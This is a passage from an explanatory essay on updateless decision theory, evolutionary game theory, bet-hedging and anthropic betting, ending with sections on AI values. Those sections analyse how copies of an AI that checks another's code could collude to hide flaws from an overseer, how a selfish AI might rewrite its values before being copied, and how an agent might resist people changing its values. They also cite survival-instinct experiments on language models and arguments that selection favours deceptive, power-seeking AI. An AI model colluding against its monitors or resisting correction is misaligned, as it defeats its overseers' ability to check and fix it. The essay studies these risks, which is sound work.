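Vanessa Kosoy, who also took part in the 2023 discussion, thinks the intuition behind UDT is largely right and that the formal versions were at fault. She works on infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning for agents whose hypotheses may leave part of the world's behaviour unspecified. She proposed, in unpublished work, that such agents "haggle". Each starts by trying for its best possible payoff and gradually lowers its demands until some coalition can guarantee its members what they ask for. If three identical hagglers play Wei Dai's game, all cooperate. If one lowers its demands much more slowly than the other two, it may defect while they cooperate. If all three lower their demands at very different speeds, all may defect.

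Kosoy doesn't regard this variety as a defect. In the game of chicken, two drivers head for each other and each prefers the other to swerve. Any sensible theory swerves against a "rock", a player that always goes straight. Two players following the same ideal theory would have to divide the advantage evenly, so a rock would do better against the theory than the theory does against itself. She concluded that no theory can do best against every opponent. Wei Dai objected that a rock isn't a decision theory, so its success doesn't raise the same puzzle. He also thought the solution would be unsatisfying if the choice among hagglers turned out to be arbitrary.

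An inherited rule, such as always going straight in Chicken, can compete with decision theories under natural selection if its bearers leave offspring. In a population of quick hagglers, such a rule or a very slow haggler would do well at first, then worse as it became common and more often met others like itself. The population would probably settle on a mixture, as it does in the prisoner's dilemma when r is 0.4. Kosoy withdrew some of her earlier claims during the discussion, and the theory was still incomplete.

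### Choosing with an imperfect copy

The algebra for UDT so far assumes that every UDT agent makes the same choice. But relatives are not exact copies, and a participant in the 2023 discussion suspected that a UDT agent with slightly different code might defect against a group whose code was identical. Wei Dai said people generally hoped that small differences would leave the choices sufficiently correlated. Otherwise the claim that UDT agents cooperate would have little practical use, since there is no reason for them all to have the same code.

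How much correlation an agent needs before cooperating is better depends on what its partner does when the correlation fails. Suppose that an imperfect copy makes the same choice as you with probability c and otherwise acts independently. Cooperating is better when c exceeds ⅓ if the copy otherwise defects, and when c exceeds ½ if it otherwise cooperates. These are the same thresholds as for *homo moralis*. If the copy otherwise tosses a coin, cooperating is worth 1.5 + 1.5c and defecting is worth 3 − 2c, so c must exceed 3/7. At that threshold, the two choices match about 71% of the time. An agent therefore can't rely only on how often relatives have acted alike in the past. Two relatives who both cooperate out of habit match every time, but if neither habit responds to the other agent's reasoning, c is zero and defecting gets 5.

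An agent's estimate of the correlation c can be accurate and still lead to the loss of cooperation. CDT in effect sets c at zero, and for a CDT mutant among UDT agents zero is correct, because the mutation that made it ignore the correlation also broke the correlation. The UDT agents are also correct about their correlation with one another, but the mutant can still exploit them.

Small errors in estimating c can also build up. Suppose all residents cooperate and estimate c at 0.7. A mutant that estimates it at 0.6 makes the same choices, so selection doesn't remove it, and estimates can drift downwards just as tolerance drifted upwards in the tag simulation. A mutant whose estimate falls below one half defects against partners who still cooperate and gets a payoff of 5. Assortment protects the residents because the mutant's relatives soon inherit the low estimate and defect against the mutant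 in return.

Agents could read each other's code instead of relying on similarity. A simple rule is to cooperate only with a program identical to one's own. Forgers can't exploit this rule, since a program identical to yours will also do what yours does. But two programs that differ by one irrelevant line would defect against each other, so any harmless mutation would leave its bearer unable to cooperate with the others. A program with a more tolerant rule has to predict what the other program will do, while the other may be trying to predict what it will do.

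*Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* discusses how two UDT agents could predict and trust each other, and relates this to their uncertainty about the results of calculations. More computing power doesn't necessarily help. Suppose one agent can finish running the other's program and see what it chooses. If it then treats that choice as settled, it no longer sees any correlation between their choices, so it defects. The weaker agent can foresee this without running the stronger one's program, so it defects too, whereas two less capable agents might have cooperated.

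### When recognising a mutant isn't enough

UDT can lose ground to CDT even if all agents can see each other's decision theories. Suppose agents meet in groups of three. Each can save its effort, which adds 0.2 to its own offspring, or call a warning, which adds 0.3 to the offspring of each of the other two. Three UDT agents all call, and each gains 0.6. A UDT agent grouped with two CDT agents saves its effort, because CDT agents never call and it would gain nothing by calling. But when two UDT agents meet one CDT agent, both UDT agents call and gain 0.3 each, while the CDT agent saves its effort and gains 0.8.

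The trouble comes in groups of two UDT agents and one CDT agent. If both UDT agents call, each gains 0.3 from the other, and if both keep their effort, each gains 0.2. They call, and the CDT agent gains 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8. They know that it will exploit them, but each still has more offspring than if neither had called. With a UDT share of p and random grouping, the average gains are:

- UDT: 0.2 + 0.2p + 0.2p²
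- CDT: 0.2 + 0.6p²

UDT agents and the other agents gain equally when half the population follows UDT. If UDT's share starts above one half, it falls to one half, and everyone then gains 0.35, less than the 0.6 they would gain if all followed UDT.

A stricter rule is to call only if both of the others follow the same rule. Its followers gain 0.6 when all three follow it and 0.2 otherwise, so they average 0.2 + 0.4p², where p is now their own share. CDT agents among them never gain more than 0.2, so their share declines. Followers of the strict rule give up 0.1 in each mixed group to deny the CDT agent 0.6. An agent that cared only about its own number of offspring in that meeting would not choose this rule. Responding to mutants can therefore require an agent to care about its rivals' success, or about a future in which its own descendants have to meet them.

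If a second group followed an equally strict rule of its own, each group would refuse to help the other, and the larger group would win. A newcomer could join either group by adopting its rule, but no agent can follow both rules. This supports a suggestion in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* that no decision algorithm is best in all possible worlds, because an algorithm's success depends partly on the algorithms that others use.

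### Shared goals and correlated choices

In Wei Dai's game, selfish UDT agents who cooperate are hard to tell apart from agents who care about one another. If a group of type-loyal agents wants its members to have as many offspring as possible, its best shared policy is the same as that of selfish UDT agents, which is to cooperate if 3p exceeds 1. The policies match because the game is symmetrical, so each member's expected payoff equals the group's average. cousin_it tried to separate caring about other TDT agents from being clever enough to cooperate with them, and found the difference hard to state formally.

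The theory is much simpler when all agents have the same utility function. A common policy that is best for one of them is then best for all, and nobody can gain by departing from it alone, so it is a Nash equilibrium for everyone to follow UDT. The prisoner's dilemma is outside this class because the outcome that is best for one player is worst for the other. *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium* tries to separate the problems decision theory can handle from those it can't. In the discussion of that post, its author recalled predicting that work on game theory would produce "a zoo of solutions" instead of one best answer.

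One-sided choices can distinguish the two kinds of cooperation. Wei Dai imagined a TDT agent that could attack and take over another without suffering for it. Suppose the attacker would gain 2 offspring and the victim would lose 5. Loyal agents would refuse to attack, since their type would lose 3 offspring overall. A selfish agent has no such reason to refuse, and Wei Dai expected TDT agents to attack. He allowed that an attacker might hold back because its decision is correlated with other agents' decisions to attack it elsewhere, but said this would still differ from caring about them.

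In reply, cousin_it imagined a TDT agent that has just woken up and hasn't yet looked at the world or its own utility function. It could commit to cooperating with every agent in the same position. If it were equally likely to be the attacker or the victim, a general rule of attacking would give it an average payoff of (2 − 5)/2 = −1.5, so it would promise not to attack. But this reasoning depends on the agent not knowing which role it will have. If large agents have large offspring, only large agents can attack, and an agent knows its size from the start, then a selfish large agent would have no reason to make the promise. A loyal one would still spare the small agents of its type.

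Helping a newborn chick is one-sided in the same way. The chick makes no choice that could be correlated with its parent's, so a selfish parent that considers only the present meeting gains nothing by feeding it. A parent with the shared goal of increasing the number of bearers of its trait feeds it anyway. A selfish updateless parent might also feed it, but only if it follows a policy it would have chosen before knowing whether it was the parent or the chick.

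## Decision rules for risks that a whole lineage shares

One claim about evolution is that natural selection favours the policy a newborn animal would commit to, if it could, before knowing whether it will be large or small, lucky or unlucky. The reasoning is that a mutation gives its bearers a single rule for every situation they may meet, and the rule spreads or disappears depending on how well they do across all those situations. If the claim is right, evolved animals are partly updateless, however they reason when they choose. Risk is a good test of the claim because we can calculate both what a newborn would want and which rule would spread. A lineage here means everyone who inherits a given rule from the same ancestor.

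### One gamble and two kinds of risk

Suppose an animal that dies after reproducing can either play safe and leave 1.5 offspring, or gamble and leave 4 in a good year and none in a bad one. Good and bad years are equally likely, so a gambler leaves 2 offspring on average.

If the risks are independent, each animal has its own good or bad year, depending, for example, on whether a predator finds its burrow. In a large lineage of gamblers, about half leave 4 offspring and half leave none, so the lineage doubles every year. A lineage that plays safe grows by a factor of only 1.5, so gambling spreads.

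If the risk is shared, as with the weather, every animal has the same kind of year. A lineage that always gambles dies out in the first bad year, but some gambling helps. If a share x of the lineage gambles, the lineage grows by a factor of 1.5 + 2.5x in a good year and 1.5 × (1 − x) in a bad one. Growth multiplies from year to year, so long-run growth depends on the product of these factors, 2.25 + 1.5x − 3.75x², which is highest at x = 0.2. The last column of the table gives the square root of the product, which is the typical growth per year.

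| Share who gamble | Growth in a good year | Growth in a bad year | Typical growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0%** | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.50 |
| **20%** | 2.0 | 1.2 | 1.55 |
| **40%** | 2.5 | 0.9 | 1.50 |
| **60%** | 3.0 | 0.6 | 1.34 |
| **100%** | 4.0 | 0 | 0 |

When a whole lineage shares the same risks, fitness defined as expected offspring doesn't tell us which lineage will last. An animal that founded a lineage of constant gamblers would have 1,024 descendants on average after ten years. That average comes from a 1 in 1,024 chance of having over a million descendants, and in all other cases there are none. A lineage in which 20% gamble grows about eightyfold in ten years if five of those years are good.

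Okasha (2011), in *Optimal Choice in the Face of Risk*, gives two approximate corrections to the mean number of offspring, both by the biologist John Gillespie. One subtracts half the variance when everyone shares a risk, and the other subtracts the variance divided by the population size when the risks are independent. The gamble has a mean of 2 and a variance of 4, so its corrected mean is 0 when everyone shares the risk and 1.96 when a population of 100 animals take it separately.

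Most real risks are partly shared. Robson (2001), in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, gives the general rule, which is to maximise:

sum over all kinds of year s of P(s) × ln(average offspring of the type's bearers in s)

Independent risks average out across a lineage before the logarithm is taken, but shared risks do not. *A biological basis for expected and non-expected utility* (Robson 1996) showed that selection therefore favours a type that is less averse to independent risks than to shared ones, and that may even choose a gamble that looks plainly worse. In Robson's example, which Okasha retells, one lottery uses a single coin toss to give everybody 9 offspring or everybody 1. The other tosses a separate coin for each individual, who gets 8.5 or 1. Anyone who counted only their own offspring would take the first lottery, but a lineage that takes it typically grows by a factor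 of 3 per generation, the square root of 9 × 1, compared with 4.75 for the second.

Hanson (1997), in *Evolved Preferences*, suggested that this may be why people seem less concerned about car accidents and heart attacks than about war, plague or ecological collapse. The suggestion is hard to test because people have other reasons to fear a disaster that also strikes everyone who might help them. Shared risks may also differ from one another. *On the biological foundation of risk preferences* distinguishes environmental changes that alter birth and death rates from natural disasters that suddenly cut the population, and finds that it is best to evaluate the two separately.

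### Why a gene would toss a coin

A lineage can't keep its share of gamblers at 20% if gambling and playing safe are inherited. Gamblers would make up 40% of it after one good year and none of it after one bad year. *How Portfolio Theory Parallels Evolutionary Biology and Predicts Design by Coin-flipping* (Cooper, 2013) explains the solution that Cooper and Robert Kaplan published in 1982. Every member inherits the same probability of gambling, and a chance event during its development or experience determines whether it gambles. This restores the proportions every year.

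Cooper's example is a population of rabbits with white or dark winter coats. White rabbits triple in number in a snowy winter and hold steady in a snowless one, and dark rabbits do the reverse. Over ten winters, half of them snowy, an all-white or all-dark population grows 243-fold. A population that starts each winter half white and half dark doubles every time, and so grows 1,024-fold. *The Evolution of Developmental Plasticity in Reproductive Characteristics* (Kaplan and Cooper, 1984) applied the idea to amphibians, whose eggs and clutches can vary greatly in size within a population.

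Robson describes a model by the economist Theodore Bergstrom in which squirrels store nuts for winters of uncertain length. Gathering enough for a long winter is dangerous, and only half the squirrels that try survive the autumn, compared with three quarters of those that gather enough for a short one. But a squirrel with the smaller store dies if the winter is long. If one winter in ten is long, the best rule makes 30% of squirrels gather the larger store. Typical survival is then about 58% a year, compared with 50% if all of them gathered it.

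The same mechanism may explain an odd result in psychology. When people guess the tosses of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, many guess heads about 60% of the time. They are right in 52% of cases, and would be right in 60% if they always guessed heads. In *The Origin of Behavior*, Brennan and Lo (2011) consider animals choosing between two acts. One yields 3 offspring in 60% of years and none in the rest, and the other yields 3 exactly when the first yields none. If the whole population shares the risk, the lineage that grows fastest chooses the first act 60% of the time. A wrong guess in a laboratory threatens no lineage, so on this account people match the odds there out of a habit left over from other choices. The best mix of choices also depends on the payoffs. In the gamble above, good years come half the time, but the lineage grows fastest when only 20% of its members gamble.

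### Whether playing safe is altruism

The 80% who play safe leave 1.5 offspring each, though gambling would give them 2 on average. Each gives up half an expected offspring, but if they all gambled, the lineage would end in the first bad year. Cooper calls this sacrifice "coin-flipping altruism". He says it doesn't depend on kinship, reciprocity or group selection, and that selfish mutants can't invade. In the running example, a mutant line that always gambled would double its share of the population in each good year and die out in the first bad one.

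Grafen, in *Formal Darwinism, the individual-as-maximizing-agent analogy and bet-hedging*, rejects the description. He counts an animal's offspring relative to the average for the population that year, because an offspring makes up more of the next generation when few others are born. With 20% gamblers, the average is 2 in a good year and 1.2 in a bad one. The two acts then score:

- gambling: ½ × 4/2 + ½ × 0/1.2 = 1
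- playing safe: ½ × 1.5/2 + ½ × 1.5/1.2 = 1

On this measure, no animal has given anything up. The measure also predicts that the share of gamblers will settle between 10% and 30%. If 10% gambled, gambling would score 1.14 and playing safe 0.98, and if 30% gambled, the scores would be 0.89 and 1.05. Grafen's measure is therefore the better guide to selection, though a cautious animal still has fewer expected offspring than a gambler.

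A simpler reason to avoid the word is that an animal that plays safe adds no offspring to anyone else, so it isn't an altruist in the biologist's sense. But a shared risk can also favour altruism in that sense. Suppose the members of a lineage leave 3 offspring in good years and 0.5 in bad ones. If they filled a common store in good years, they would leave 2.5 then, and their relatives would leave 0.8 in bad years. Average offspring would fall from 1.75 to 1.65, but typical growth would rise from 1.22 to 1.41.

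### What the newborn would have to want

Whether a newborn would commit to the 20% rule depends on its preferences. A newborn that wanted as many offspring as possible would commit to gambling every year, and so would one that wanted the highest expected number of descendants, since constant gamblers have the highest. Both would be following an updateless policy, and both lineages would almost certainly die out. A newborn would commit to the 20% rule if it valued the logarithm of its lineage's size, so that every doubling was equally good and extinction was infinitely bad.

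The economist Curry used Grafen's result to propose another possibility. If individuals want many offspring relative to everyone else, maximising expected utility leads them to the choices that selection favours. Okasha doubts that evolution could produce this preference, because an animal would have to track how many offspring the rest of the population had. A coin toss during development has the same effect without requiring the preference.

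An updateless agent can still use evidence. Suppose an early thaw precedes 80% of good years and only 20% of bad ones. The best rule is to gamble with 68% probability after a thaw and never otherwise, which raises typical growth from 1.55 to 1.81. Selection favours using such signs, just as it favours using local information in Rayo and Robson's model. A policy chosen at birth can include an instruction for each sign, so an updateless animal and one that updates may behave identically. Their behaviour differs when what an agent would do after one observation affects what it gets after another.

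### Counterfactual mugging

The standard example of this is counterfactual mugging, which Wei Dai used against two of his own designs for a selfish agent. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. It asks the agent for a small payment if the coin lands tails, and gives a large reward if the coin lands heads and it predicts that the agent would have paid after tails. An agent that has seen tails gains nothing by paying, but an updateless agent pays anyway, because a policy of paying had the higher expected payoff before the toss.

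Suppose the payment removes 0.2 offspring, the reward adds 1, and every animal otherwise leaves 1. Each animal meets the predictor once, with its own coin toss. Payers leave 2 offspring after heads and 0.8 after tails, an average of 1.4, while refusers leave 1. After ten generations, a lineage of payers is about 29 times as large as a lineage of refusers.

An animal that pays after tails still gets nothing for it. But about as many of its relatives saw heads, and they collected the reward because they inherited the same disposition to pay. So heads, which was only a possibility for the animal, actually happened to other members of its lineage. A newborn that cared only about its own expected offspring would also commit to paying, so here the claim holds even for a selfish animal.

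Payers can do better than refusers even if the predictor sometimes makes mistakes. Their chance of the reward after heads must exceed the refusers' chance by more than the payment divided by the reward, which is 20 percentage points here. If the predictor is right about 60% of payers and 60% of refusers, the gap is exactly 20 points and the two types do equally well. A mutant that refuses but that the predictor always mistakes for a payer leaves 1.5 offspring on average and spreads.

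Whether payers outgrow refusers also depends on whether they all share one coin toss. With separate tosses, payers outgrow refusers if the payment is less than 1 offspring. If a single toss decides for the whole generation, payers multiply by 2 after heads and by 1 minus the payment after tails, so they outgrow refusers in the long run only if the payment is below 0.5. At a payment of 0.9, a newborn that wanted to maximize its expected number of offspring would still commit to paying, but under a shared toss its lineage would shrink by more than half in a typical generation.

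No animal meets a predictor of this kind, but animals respond to one another's dispositions. Revenge is the most likely natural counterpart. Suppose a victim of theft loses 0.5 offspring, and loses another 0.2 if it attacks the thief. If thieves can tell who would retaliate, they might rob retaliators at one opportunity in ten and others at six in ten. Retaliators then lose 0.07 offspring per opportunity and others lose 0.3. If thieves can't tell, and rob everyone at six opportunities in ten, retaliators lose 0.42 and others still lose 0.3.

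After a theft, retaliating gains the victim nothing unless it deters later thieves, just as paying after tails gains the payer nothing. Anger can make an animal retaliate without any thought of thefts that didn't happen. A follower of CDT would also retaliate to protect its reputation, so only revenge with no witnesses and no prospect of another meeting supports the claim about commitment at birth. People sometimes seem to want revenge even then. But if their ancestors lived in small groups, where victims usually met the thief again, a causal explanation would cover that too.

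### Sleeping Beauty's bets

In the usual version of the Sleeping Beauty problem, an experimenter puts Beauty to sleep on Sunday and tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, she wakes only on Monday. If it lands tails, she wakes on Monday, is given a drug that erases her memory of that day, and wakes again on Tuesday. Philosophers disagree about what probability she should give to heads when she wakes. "Halfers" say one half, because she knew in advance that she would wake. "Thirders" say one third, because only one of the three possible awakenings follows heads.

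Armstrong avoids the question by asking what she should pay, each time she wakes, for the same coupon as in his Snow White example, which pays £1 after tails. Suppose that the price is £x and that she decides on her policy before the toss. If every copy's winnings count in full, the policy of buying is worth:

½ × (−x) + ½ × 2(1 − x) = 1 − 1.5x

She should then buy at any price below £2/3, as a thirder would. If she averages over the copies that exist, buying is worth ½ × (−x) + ½ × (1 − x) = ½ − x, and she should buy only below £1/2, as a halfer would. The chance of tails is ½ in both calculations. The prices differ because two copies win if the coin lands tails, and she counts both wins only if she adds them up.

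The betting odds that selection favors depend on whether the whole lineage shares a risk. Imagine a species in which a coin toss gives each parent one offspring after heads or two identical ones after tails. The young can't tell whether they have a twin, but each can stake a little of its own reproduction on a bet that it does. The prize is 0.01 offspring, added to the 1 that each would otherwise leave. If every family has its own toss, the lineage's growth depends on total winnings, and selection favors betting when the stake is less than two thirds of the prize. If a single toss decides for all families, twice as many animals win after tails as lose after heads, but the lineage is also twice as large. Each win therefore adds half as much in proportion, and selection favors betting only when the stake is less than about half the prize. In both cases, the animals need no opinion about how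 likely they are to have a twin.

Armstrong extends his answer to agents who are not exact copies. He defines a linking as a restriction on two agents' joint decisions, such as "we will both buy or both refuse". A linking is self-confirming if the agents' decisions make it true whenever both believe it. An agent that follows anthropic decision theory accepts a self-confirming linking with any other agent that would do the same. It then maximises expected utility given the linking, using the coin's ordinary probabilities.

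He compares this to a mystical brand that compels its bearers to cooperate with one another. A causal decision theorist would decline the brand, but a common ancestor of all the agents would want them all to accept it. This resembles the claim about commitment at birth, except that the ancestor chooses instead of the newborn. But selection can't enforce the ancestor's wishes, because descendants could fake the brand, just as impostors can fake a green beard.

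Selfish agents are harder to handle, because they share no goal for which a common policy could be best. Armstrong at first argued that they should pay up to £1/2, by analogy with agents who average. *Anthropic decision theory for selfish agents* defends £2/3 with a story about gnomes. In this version, one human is created if the coin lands heads and two if it lands tails, each in a separate cell. Each cell already contains a gnome, which will adopt the goals of any human who appears there. A gnome is equally likely to be in either cell, so there are four equally likely cases. A human joins it in three of them, and the coin has landed tails in two of those three. The gnome would therefore advise a selfish human to pay up to £2/3.

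A gnome that cared about humans only when its own cell was occupied would tell total utilitarians, who add up everyone's winnings, to pay up to £4/5. That is more than the £2/3 they should pay, because the gnome ignores the loss when the only human is in the other cell. A selfish human might also ignore this loss if he regards whoever is in the other cell as somebody else. In the 2017 version of his paper, Armstrong accepts £2/3 on this physical view of identity and keeps £1/2 for the psychological view, as in the Snow White example. The disagreement was largely about what "selfish" means. Selection doesn't resolve it, because both twins' offspring count towards their lineage no matter which twin each regards as itself.

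### Events that no ancestor met

An agent that commits itself at birth can take account of anything it believes might happen, while selection can act only on what did happen to its ancestors. If Bergstrom's squirrels meet a long winter once in a thousand years on average, the best rule is for 0.3% of them to gather the larger store. But during 500 years without a long winter, a lineage that never takes this precaution outgrows one that does by a factor of about 1.65. If the careful lineage has disappeared by the time the long winter arrives, the species dies out, even though a newborn that knew the true odds would have kept the precaution.

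The difference is greatest for an event that occurs once. Suppose the predictor visits a population only once and tosses one coin for everybody. Until then, a disposition to pay it has made no difference to anyone's number of offspring, so any payers are there by chance or because the disposition came with some other trait. The payers leave twice as many offspring as the refusers if the coin lands heads, and 20% fewer if it lands tails. Only the side that came up affects who is alive afterwards, whereas an updateless agent pays after tails entirely because of what would have happened after heads. An evolved animal might still pay if it inherited a general habit of keeping bargains from ancestors that often met similar cases, just as an angry animal may attack a thief it will never see again.

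## What follows for the values given to AI systems

The people who build an AI system can give it values that its predecessors never needed in order to survive. They can write a utility function for it or train it until it behaves as they want. Selection explains why most brains have preferences that refer to their owner, but it gives a designer no reason to build such preferences into a machine.

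### Whose position goes into the function

A designer who wants a machine to share someone's preferences has to decide whose position those preferences should refer to. A selfish woman's utility function is u(w, i), where w is the world and i is her own position in it. A machine that learns this function from her could use it in three ways. If it puts its own position in place of hers, it will seek money and safety for itself. If it keeps her position, it will seek them for her. If it adds up the results for everyone's position, it will be impartial.

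A commenter on *Where do selfish values come from?* asked whether an agent has to be the person it cares about, or whether that person could carry it in a backpack. A personal assistant program is an agent of the second kind. If every copy of the program prefers what is best for "my user", two copies will prefer different outcomes when their users bid for the same flat. Their preference is indexical but not selfish, like a parent's concern for "my children".

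Human preferences may be the wrong thing for AI systems to copy. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, see little wrong with an assistant that follows its user's preferences if it can't significantly affect anyone else. They object to letting one person's preferences control a system that could shape humanity's whole future. They also discuss arguments that natural selection shaped our values regardless of whether they were correct. By analogy, someone who learns that a pill gave him his belief about where baobab trees grow should stop relying on that belief, even though it may be true.

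Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, whom Dale and Saad cite, argue that evolution undermines egoistic values in this way but not impartial benevolence. The two-stage argument gives them some support. A pointer to oneself spreads whether or not one's own welfare matters more than other people's. Selection removes general benevolence, so it can't be the direct source of anyone's general benevolence. Dale and Saad call the status of such arguments extremely controversial, but add that an AI might revise its values in response to one even if it is unsound.

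Evolved selfishness can also reach an AI system through its training text. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) put language models in a simulated world where they needed energy to survive, without telling them to survive. All the models tried to survive, but in different ways. Some put their own preservation first, some gave up resources for the group, and some reproduced to their own detriment. The study attributes this behavior to human writing, which is full of reasoning about survival that models pick up as they learn to predict the text. If so, the models acquired these habits from people, whom natural selection had shaped, without going through selection themselves.

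### Selfish machines and their copies

Wei Dai remarked in passing that building selfish AIs would probably be a bad idea. His example of the egoist about to be copied gives one reason. No human has ever been copied, but operators start new copies of AI programs all the time. A selfish AI that expects to be copied has a motive to rewrite its values beforehand, so that its copies will make sacrifices for one another. Its designers would then have to deal with values they hadn't chosen.

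The rewritten AI would probably have something close to a type-loyal preference, caring about all its copies but not about people. Another commenter on Wei Dai's post suggested that a selfish agent could reach the same result by writing a more powerful AI that cares about the agent. The new AI wouldn't be selfish, because it would want someone else to prosper. A designer therefore can't count on an indexical preference lasting in an agent that can edit or write software.

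Indexical values still have an advantage, because they give copies of a model conflicting interests. Suppose one copy writes code and another checks it. The writer can hide a flaw that diverts 3 units of computing time to its own purposes. If the checker reports the flaw, the overseer gives it 1 unit and the writer gets nothing. If each copy wants computing time only for itself, the checker gains 1 unit by reporting and nothing by staying silent, so it reports. If both want computing time for the same project, the project gets 3 units when the checker stays silent and only 1 when it reports, so it stays silent.

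Copies of an AI system that share a goal work well together, but for the same reason they are poor at checking one another. This does no harm if the overseer has the same goal, since the copy that writes the work then has no reason to hide a flaw. But an error in the shared goal would affect both the copy that writes the work and the copy that checks it.

Selfishness is a weak safeguard, though. A selfish writer could offer the checker 2 of its 3 units to stay silent. If the copies can make binding deals, the overseer's reward for a report has to exceed 3 units whether they are selfish or not. Selfish updateless copies may not need a deal. Before either knows its role, a policy of hiding flaws and never reporting them is worth 1.5 units to each, while hiding and reporting them is worth only 0.5, so both would choose to collude. The checker is reliable only if it is selfish, knows its role,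 and ignores what it would have agreed to earlier.

Experiments can test whether current models treat their copies differently. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) had pairs of models play 20 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, a model received 10 points and chose how many to put in a common pool, which grew by a factor of 1.6 before the two divided it equally. Each point given therefore reduced the giver's total by 0.2 and raised its partner's by 0.8. A selfish evidential theorist would give if it thought its partner had more than a one in four chance of matching its choice.

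Long and Teplica told some models that they faced another AI agent and others that they faced themselves. In their first study the second statement was false. GPT-4o was really playing Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick was playing Qwen3. When both players had instructions to maximise their own payoff, the models gave between 2.0 and 3.3 points more per round if they believed they faced themselves. When both had instructions to put collective welfare first, they gave between 0.4 and 2.8 points less. (One sentence in the paper has the selfish pairs giving less too, but its table of results shows the increase.)

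Evidential reasoning would predict the increase among selfish players, but the decrease among the others is hard to reconcile with loyalty to one's copies. Most of the effect disappeared when Long and Teplica reworded the instructions, stopped repeating the rules and no longer asked for reasons. The selfish pairs then changed their contributions by between −0.6 and +0.5 points. The models may have been responding more to the wording than to an idea of themselves. The experiment gives no evidence about which disposition would spread, because nothing in it was inherited and no model gained or lost copies by its choices.

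### Whether an updateless agent keeps its values

An AI's values will stay as its designers left them only if the AI doesn't want to change them. Demski and colleagues treat this as a question of whether an agent trusts its later self to make decisions. It does if, given the chance, it wouldn't prefer to modify that later self.

Their simplest theorem concerns UDT 1.1, a version of updateless decision theory that chooses a complete policy all at once. They assume that every policy that includes rewriting oneself has a counterpart that looks the same from outside but involves no rewriting. In their example, one robot changes its circuits with a soldering iron, while the other only pretends to and then behaves as the changed robot would. They also assume that the world is fair, meaning that an agent's results depend only on its outward behaviour. Under these assumptions, the two policies have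 the same expected utility, so the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself.

No powerful agent could work out its response to every possible observation in advance. UDT 1.0 chooses one response at a time, which is more realistic, but an agent that does this can fail to coordinate its own choices. Suppose an agent must press a red or a green button twice and forgets its first choice before making the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it believes with probability p that it pressed red the first time, the expected payoff of the second press is 5p dollars for red and 10(1 − p) dollars for green. It therefore presses red whenever p exceeds two thirds, though pressing green both times would have been better. An agent like this has a reason to rewrite itself to follow UDT 1.1.

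Demski and colleagues prove that UDT 1.0 doesn't prefer to rewrite itself if such failures of coordination never arise. In a more demanding version of the theorem, the agent doesn't know what it will choose later, only that it will choose by the same rule. This version lets each rewrite change only one response. It also requires the agent to know how good its best later choice will be before knowing what that choice is. They compare this to knowing the value of your next chess move before you have found it.

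The theorems are described as "mathematical sketches". A real agent has limited time to calculate, and its first guesses about calculations it hasn't done may be almost arbitrary, so a policy that looked best at the start could be a bad one to keep.

The fairness assumption can fail when others can inspect an agent. If other agents respond to the utility function in an AI's code and not just to its behaviour, an egoistic AI can gain by changing that function, just as an egoist in the team game would gain by visibly becoming a mild altruist. The assumption also fails when a developer searches a model's internals for unwanted goals.

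The theorems also apply equally to good and bad values. An updateless agent devoted to paperclips would have no more reason to rewrite itself than one devoted to human welfare. An agent that doesn't want to change its own values may also resist people's attempts to change them. Demski and colleagues hope that later work will extend the idea of trust to this case, so that an AI would willingly let people modify it.

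### Breeding or wild evolution

Even if designers give AI systems the values they want, competition may change which systems people go on to copy. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that it will, and that the most successful AIs will probably have undesirable traits. Hendrycks relies on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, some kinds survive and reproduce more than others, and offspring resemble their parents. AI systems meet these conditions if developers build many of them, drop the unsuccessful ones and carry features of the rest into new systems. Hendrycks expects companies and armies under competitive pressure to favour AIs that replace human workers, deceive others and gain power.

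*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws on Hendrycks's paper, uses "selfish" in a special sense, for traits that expand AIs' influence at humans' expense. One example is an AI manager that lays off thousands of workers, perhaps without believing it has done anything wrong. Such a trait doesn't require an indexical preference. A group of loyal A-bearers that took everything from people and shared it among themselves would count as selfish, even though each would make sacrifices for the others. So Hendrycks's conclusion could hold even if the AIs stayed loyal to one another.

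In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich reply that dog breeding also meets Lewontin's three conditions, yet breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient by killing aggressive ones or preventing them from reproducing. They argue that Hendrycks's conclusion depends on blind selection, in which nobody chooses who reproduces. AI systems are still domesticated in their sense, because people decide which ones to develop, release and copy. GPT-5, for example, did not come from GPT-4 competing in the wild and making slightly different copies of itself.

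Boudry and Friederich don't think domestication makes AI safe, since some breeders want fighting dogs and an army might want lethal machines. They accept that competition can produce results nobody intended, but note that airlines and the nuclear industry became safer while competing because customers and regulators demanded it. They concede that AI will be harder to regulate because it has so many uses and its developers understand it poorly. But they point out that breeders successfully bred plants and animals for centuries without knowing any genetics, although they occasionally produced a poisonous potato variety.

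The dispute continued in 2026, when the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a paper on "evolvable AI". Its abstract, reproduced in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, contrasts "breeder" scenarios, where people set the criteria and control reproduction, with "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises from an open environment. In a statement from Hungary's HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Müller warned that evolving AI systems would be particularly hard to control. Boudry answered in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) that selection alone doesn't make AIs selfish or dangerous, and that whether they become so depends entirely on the selection pressures and who controls reproduction.

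By July the two sides disagreed mainly about timing. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) note in *Reply to Boudry* that Boudry agrees uncontrolled evolution is dangerous but thinks they overstate how close it is. They appeal to the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Rana and Singh (2026) find the contrast between breeders and ecosystems useful but say in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators can't act on it without measurable thresholds. Without such measurements, it is hard to say who is right about timing.

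### Selection without selfish agents

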